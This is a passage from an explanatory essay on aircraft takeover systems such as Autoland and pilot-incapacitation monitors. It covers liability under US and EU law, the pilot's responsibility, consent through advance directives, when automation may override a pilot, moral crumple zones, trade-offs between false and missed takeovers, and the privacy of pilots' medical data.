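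A US law of 1994 also bars most claims against the makers of small aircraft after 18 years, but a newly added part starts its own 18-year period. The King Air that landed itself in Colorado dates from 1984, so a claim against its builder over the original design would probably fail. A claim about the Autoland installed in February 2025 could succeed until 2043.

#### The manufacturer in a European court

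The EU's new product liability directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, so it would cover this aircraft. An aircraft delivered before then stays under the 1985 directive, unless somebody later modifies it substantially.

Under the new directive, software is a product, and a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or the law requires. An injured passenger does not have to prove negligence. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that arises after delivery because it updated the software or failed to supply an update needed for safety.

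The biggest change for a case like this concerns evidence. Only the manufacturer is likely to know why the monitor registered the captain as collapsed. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant records, and can presume a defect if it refuses. The court can also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in normal use, or when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely.

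When a monitor takes control from a healthy pilot, the takeover looks like an obvious malfunction. The manufacturer could argue that it was not one, because every monitor gives some false alarms and this one stayed within its certified rate. No court has yet ruled on that argument under the new directive. Passengers could reasonably answer that people boarding an airliner expect its safety equipment not to throw them against the ceiling, however low the false alarm rate.

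#### The pilot

The captain is the person least likely to pay damages. Passengers would normally sue the airline, which is liable for its employees' actions, and the Montreal Convention lets an employee acting within his job rely on the airline's limits on liability. Although § 91.3 makes the captain "directly responsible," a court deciding a claim for damages would still ask whether he had behaved unreasonably. It is hard to see what he did wrong if the monitor gave him no chance to respond.

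His position would be worse if he had missed two prompts because he was watching a film. The airline could then hardly claim that its employees had not been negligent, and the manufacturer would blame him for much of the harm. If he held an American licence, the FAA could also act against it for careless operation.

These arguments depend on knowing who had control at each moment. A takeover system should therefore record when it prompted the pilot, what he answered, when it took control and when his override worked. Without that record, a court might blame a pilot for six seconds in which he was responsible for the aircraft but could not fly it.

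## When a machine may override a person: the ethical questions

A court can decide who pays for a false takeover without deciding whether anyone should have given the machine that power. Almost nobody would object if an aircraft landed itself after its pilot collapsed. Explaining why that takeover was permissible is harder, and the explanation matters when the pilot is awake and wants control back.

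### Agreeing before take-off

An unconscious pilot cannot consent to a machine taking control, so he has to consent beforehand. Patients can do this with an advance care directive, which records the treatments they would want if they could no longer decide. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt proposes a similar "advance control directive" for autonomous weapons that act too fast for a person to follow, or that do so little for so long that nobody can keep paying attention. A commander would work through simulations with experts, then authorise what the machine may do while nobody can intervene.

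The idea fits a pilot better than a commander in one respect. Devitt considers the objection that a commander, unlike a patient, does not risk his own body by signing. A pilot does risk his own body, and he is asking for help, while a commander may be authorising force against other people. However, patients first used care directives in the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding, whereas a pilot would be requesting an intervention.

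A care directive is valid only if the patient had mental capacity and enough information when making it. By the same standard, a pilot who knows only that his aircraft can land itself does not have enough information, because he does not know that Autoland cannot detect other traffic. The first 737 MAX pilots could not have consented to MCAS, because Boeing had not told them about it. Directives also carry more legal weight when they follow repeated conversations with experts, so practice in a simulator should count for more than a signature on a purchase form.

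The most serious objection comes from medicine. Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and people cannot plan for every possibility. A pilot might likewise agree to an automatic landing without foreseeing that he would wake up at 500 feet with a better plan.

She replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions they have planned for. This works well for Autoland, since landing at a suitable airport is a much narrower problem than care at the end of life, and a pilot who wakes up can withdraw his consent by pressing a button. It works less well for a pilot with hypoxia, who may cancel without realising he is impaired. He could agree beforehand that the machine should ignore him in that state, but his earlier judgement would then overrule his later one, which is reasonable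 only if there is good evidence that the later one is impaired.

#### Whether passengers make the pilot's consent unnecessary

A patient's right to refuse treatment for herself does not give a pilot the right to refuse a rescue on behalf of his passengers, who never agreed to fly with nobody in control. Airlines already accept this, since a first officer does not need an unresponsive captain's permission to take over. An airline pilot's consent would also be weak evidence of what he wanted, since he might lose his job for refusing.

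The passengers' interests can justify a takeover that the pilot never agreed to, but only if the system makes them safer overall, because a mistaken takeover would hurt them too. The pilot should still know what the system does, since he has to work with it. His consent matters most when he flies alone, but even then it is not the only consideration, because an aircraft without a conscious pilot can kill people on the ground.

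### Telling failure from disagreement

Pilots sometimes break a normal rule for a good reason, and in an emergency American law allows them to. The European Cockpit Association's position paper *The Human and the concepts of Extended Minimum Crew Operations* includes adapting procedures when necessary among the skills of a good pilot. A machine that treated every deviation as a failure would take control when the pilot's judgement was most valuable. On Qantas 72, for example, the captain was right to pull against the computers.

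A deviation should therefore count as a failure only when something else supports that conclusion:

| What the pilot does | A good reason for it | What would suggest a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the planned route | A storm or a sick passenger | She answers nobody, and the aircraft is flying out of range of any airport |
| Descends without clearance | A loss of cabin pressure | She has selected an altitude below the terrain |
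| Heads for a field instead of a runway | The engines have failed | The engines are working and a runway is within reach |
| Ignores a warning | She knows that a sensor is faulty | Independent sensors confirm the warning |

Somebody has to write such a table before the flight. If left to do it alone, a manufacturer might choose the signs that its equipment detects most easily, and pilots might rule out nearly every takeover. The regulator should make the final decision, after pilots have had a chance to describe the good reasons that an engineer would not think of.

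Pilots' organisations would go further and leave the decision with the pilot in flight. ECA and IFALPA's *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation* argues that AI should only offer the pilot options and indicate its confidence in them, and that pilots must be able to override any automation that uses AI output. The paper's reason is that an experienced pilot can find solutions outside an AI system's decision trees.

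An impaired pilot may sound as sure as an unimpaired one, and if he always has the last word, the machine cannot help him. Four aviation doctors, Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025), point out in *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations* that a drowsy or preoccupied pilot may deny that anything is wrong or fail to notice it.

Medical monitoring might provide evidence that does not depend on what the pilot says. *MOREALIS Health Monitoring in Pilots* (2024) describes a system for single-seat microlight aircraft that would continuously measure a pilot's medical signs and sort them into graded levels. It would show the level to the pilot and pass it to the system that manages the aircraft's interventions. Engineers could adjust the limits for each pilot, since a pulse that is normal for one person may be alarming in another.

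But an abnormal reading shows only a physical change in the pilot, which doesn't mean his decision is wrong. The readings may also be unreliable. ALPA (2025), the North American pilots' union, maintains that current technology cannot reliably detect incapacitation in flight. ALPA has an interest in keeping two pilots in the cockpit, but Simons and colleagues agree about the technology.

A machine should overrule a pilot who is awake only if she does something dangerous for no apparent reason and there is independent evidence that she is impaired. An exception makes sense when the action is so clearly fatal that her reasons hardly matter, as when Auto-GCAS steers an aircraft away from the ground. If the evidence is mixed, the machine should question the pilot, suggest an alternative and alert somebody else, but leave her in control. Some impaired pilots would then crash when a machine that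 took over on weaker evidence could have saved them.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that after an accident, the nearest human operator may be blamed for an automated system they barely controlled. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the operator's expense.

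One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Cooling water was draining through a valve that had jammed open. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which was full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. The plant's managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filter that clogged and started the accident. But within about two weeks, a front-page newspaper headline blamed the accident primarily on human error.

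Elish sees the same pattern in the coverage of Air France 447. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. By that standard, the autopilot on that flight had not malfunctioned. The trouble lay in the handover, which was not certified, so the pilots were left as the only part of the system that could have failed. In her summary, control is now shared but "responsibility has not scaled accordingly."

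After the Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the local police chief said that the company would probably not be at fault and that she had not ruled out charges against the backup driver. Two months later, investigators released a preliminary report that described the failures in Uber's software.

Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not tell that the machine had malfunctioned unless patients reported pain. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when the fault had already been traced to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that an operator is more likely to become a crumple zone, taking the blame for the machine's failure, after a sudden, highly publicised accident. A false takeover of an airliner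 would fit that description, and the captain would be especially likely to be blamed if awake with a few seconds to act.

#### Whether the idea excuses too much

The co-pilot of Air France 447 held the nose up while the aircraft was stalled, and Elish accepts that the crew had enough information to react. Calling the crew a crumple zone could excuse serious mistakes and make them harder to learn from. Her evidence is also limited to a few accidents and their coverage in the American press. She is writing about perceptions of blame, and the official French report discussed training and cockpit design as well as the pilots.

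But one party's blame does not reduce another's. The co-pilot can be at fault for holding the nose up, and the designers for a display that did not show him why the autopilot had disconnected. Elish's idea is most useful as a reminder to look for a second fault after finding the first.

#### How much the pilot should answer for

Devitt gives three usual conditions for moral responsibility: freedom to decide, knowledge of the circumstances and the ability to act. A pilot who cannot override a takeover lacks the ability to act, so he should not be held responsible for what the aircraft does until he regains control. He is still responsible for what he did before the takeover, such as choosing to fly at 34,000 feet without oxygen.

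If a pilot can cancel the machine's takeover with one button, and has the time and knowledge to do so, leaving the machine in control is partly his own decision. An override he lacks the time or knowledge to use does not make him responsible. The Lion Air crew could have stopped MCAS by moving two switches, but nobody had told them that MCAS existed. Similarly, a pilot who gets control back suddenly should not become fully responsible the moment the autopilot disconnects, because he needs time to understand what the aircraft is doing.

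Devitt also distinguishes three kinds of soldier who may do wrong. "Bad apples" know what they ought to do and deliberately do something else. "Mad apples" have lost the ability to judge. "Cooked apples" are sane but have lost awareness or control because they play a small part in a complicated system, so they end up in the moral crumple zone. A pilot who enters a fatal dive could be any of the three, depending on whether he was malicious, hypoxic or misled by his displays, and only the malicious pilot would deserve full blame.

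Pilots should not automatically be excused when a machine has control, though. ECA and IFALPA warn that if it is unclear whether the pilot or the system is responsible, people may act to avoid liability instead of making the best decision. For example, a pilot who doubts the machine's landing may let it continue because he would be blamed if he cancelled it and crashed. It is fairer to judge whether his decision to cancel or do nothing was reasonable given what he knew.

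When the pilot is not responsible, the people who gave the machine its authority should answer for what it does. These include the engineers who chose what would trigger a takeover, the airline that decided how to use the system, and the regulator that approved it. Each can blame the others, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the "problem of many hands". Devitt's directive would partly solve this by listing in advance the functions the manufacturer answers for and the behaviour the commander has authorised. A takeover system could have a similar document that names a person for each decision. That person would have to explain the decision and change it if it was wrong, whoever pays the damages.

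### Deaths from acting and deaths from failing to act

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and you can divert it onto another track where it will kill one. Some people think diverting it is wrong because killing is worse than letting die. A false takeover that ends in a crash is like diverting the trolley, because the victims would have been safe if the machine had done nothing. In a missed takeover, the pilot's illness endangers people and the machine fails to protect them.

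In FLYING's *How Will Self-Flying Aircraft Make Ethical Choices?*, Luuk van Dijk, an engineer who founded a company that develops flight control systems for autonomous aircraft, doubts that such dilemmas matter much in the air. He thinks nobody should build a system that has to choose whom to kill each time it lands, and adds that human pilots rarely get to weigh two bad options either. He is probably right about individual flights, but a designer who decides how readily the machine takes control makes a choice of this kind for thousands of flights at once.

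The same article describes a proposal by Michael Fisher, a computer scientist at the University of Manchester, to give aircraft an "ethical ordering" that puts human life first, then animals, then property. A damaged aircraft that could land in a car park beside a school, a field of animals or an empty road would land on the road. The ordering is sensible, but it does not help with takeovers, because human lives are at stake whether the pilot or the machine has control.

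Suppose, with invented figures, that 12 people a year die because their pilots collapse. A takeover system would reduce this to two, but its false takeovers would kill three other people. Total deaths would fall from 12 to five, so a designer who weighed all deaths equally would install it. If she counted each death from a false takeover as w times as bad as one from a missed takeover, she would install it only if:

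3w + 2 < 12

So w, the weight given to false takeovers, must be less than about 3.3. A designer who set it higher would be accepting seven extra deaths a year to avoid causing three.

The best argument for giving the three deaths extra weight is fairness. The people killed were on flights that did not need help, and the designer put them at risk for the benefit of others. The argument is weaker before anyone has boarded because, if the risks are spread evenly, no passenger knows whether her pilot will collapse or her machine will malfunction, and the system improves every passenger's chances.

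Passengers with two alert pilots gain much less from the machine than passengers with one, but a false takeover could hurt them just as badly. So the designer should give the machine less authority when there are two pilots. This follows from comparing the risks on each kind of flight, even if deaths from false takeovers are counted as no worse than other deaths.

Failing to act can also be a choice. When Uber's engineers disabled automatic emergency braking, they chose which kind of accident they would rather risk. Devitt similarly wants commanders to take responsibility for what their machines fail to do. In one of her examples, an autonomous vessel could help people on a stranded ship but would reveal its position by doing so.

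Designers should therefore weigh deaths from missed and false takeovers equally when one design clearly saves more lives. When the totals are equal, they can reasonably give slightly more weight to deaths from false takeovers. For example, if a less sensitive version of the invented system led to four deaths from missed takeovers and one from a false takeover, the total would still be five, and the less sensitive version would be the better choice. Designers should also require a clear margin before relying on their figures, because the estimate of lives saved usually comes from the company selling the system, and incapacitation is too rare to check it quickly.

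### Pilots' medical data

A machine that monitors a pilot's health has to collect data about the pilot on every flight, even when nothing is wrong. ECA and IFALPA describe this data as "deeply personal". They accept that eye tracking or heart monitoring could help measure fatigue and workload, but want participation to be voluntary and oppose any use of the data for surveillance, punishment or profit.

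ECA raised this worry as early as 2006 over the SAFEE project's plans to monitor behaviour in the cockpit, according to meeting minutes published by the European Commission. It suggested guidelines on handling the data so that pilots would not have to fear being pursued after an accident.

Privacy can also affect safety. *Aeromedical, Aviation Psychological & Pilot Associations Join Forces*, a statement from the European Society of Aerospace Medicine, quotes ECA's president in 2015 as saying that pilots must be able to trust their medical examiners if they are to speak openly. A pilot who expects an unusual heart reading to end her career has a reason to hide symptoms from everyone, including her doctor. AOPA's *Survey researches when aviators seek medical help* mentions a study that seemed to show military pilots hiding certain ailments, though this evidence is thin and second-hand.

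Regulators have tried to accommodate both safety and privacy. After the Germanwings crash, a task force set up by EASA concluded that medical checks could be improved more than cockpit doors. It also considered drug and alcohol tests, and said it had made a particular effort on medical secrecy in its six recommendations.

The EU's AI Act bans AI that detects employees' emotions at work. The European Commission's *Recital 44*, which reproduces one of the Act's explanatory notes, gives the imbalance of power between employers and employees as a reason, and exempts systems used strictly for medical or safety purposes. Fatigue monitoring does not need the exemption because, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains, the Act treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion, and mentions professional pilots as an example.

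A system designed to detect malice would be harder to justify legally. The EU AI Act's *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system* also covers inferring a person's intentions from biometric data. If the ban applied, the manufacturer would probably have to rely on the safety exemption, and a safety benefit would be hard to show because machines are so poor at inferring intent.

#### Whether monitoring should be voluntary

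The pilots with the most to hide are the most likely to refuse voluntary monitoring. Pilots already have to pass medical examinations, so compulsory monitoring could also be justified if it prevented enough crashes. But nobody has shown that it would, and until somebody does, the unions are right to insist that monitoring be voluntary.

Much of the intrusion is also avoidable. The aircraft could analyse the readings on board, use them to decide whether to prompt the pilot or take over, and delete them after an uneventful flight. A false alarm would then not appear on her medical record. A doctor has to know about a confirmed seizure, because she might have another one, but the doctor could be independent of the airline. An airline that received every reading would be tempted to use them to decide whose contract to renew.

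#### What passengers have told researchers

Passengers care a lot about the pilot's condition. For *Passenger Attitudes to Flying on a Single-Pilot Commercial Aircraft*, Stewart and Harris (2019) held four focus groups, all of which brought up the Germanwings crash, then surveyed 117 people in Britain. Of the 109 whose answers they could fully analyse, 45.9 per cent would take a short flight with one pilot, 48.6 per cent would not and the rest were unsure. Concerns about the pilot's health, rest and workload distinguished those who would fly from those who would not better than trust in technology or ticket price did.

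The survey asked people to suppose somebody could guarantee that the pilot was healthy and alert, which no monitor can do. Respondents also chose to take part, so the percentages may not represent British passengers in general.

Passengers may accept a great deal of machine authority once they have evidence that it is safe. *Feasibility and Challenges of Pilotless Passenger Aircraft* (2025), a study from Kingston University in London, reports that only 23 per cent of 312 passengers were willing to fly without a pilot. When asked to assume that pilotless aircraft had a better safety record than human pilots, about 78 per cent said they were likely or highly likely to do so. But 93 per cent of respondents were between 18 and 34, and older passengers may be harder to convince. Neither survey covered how much medical privacy pilots should give up to make passengers safer.
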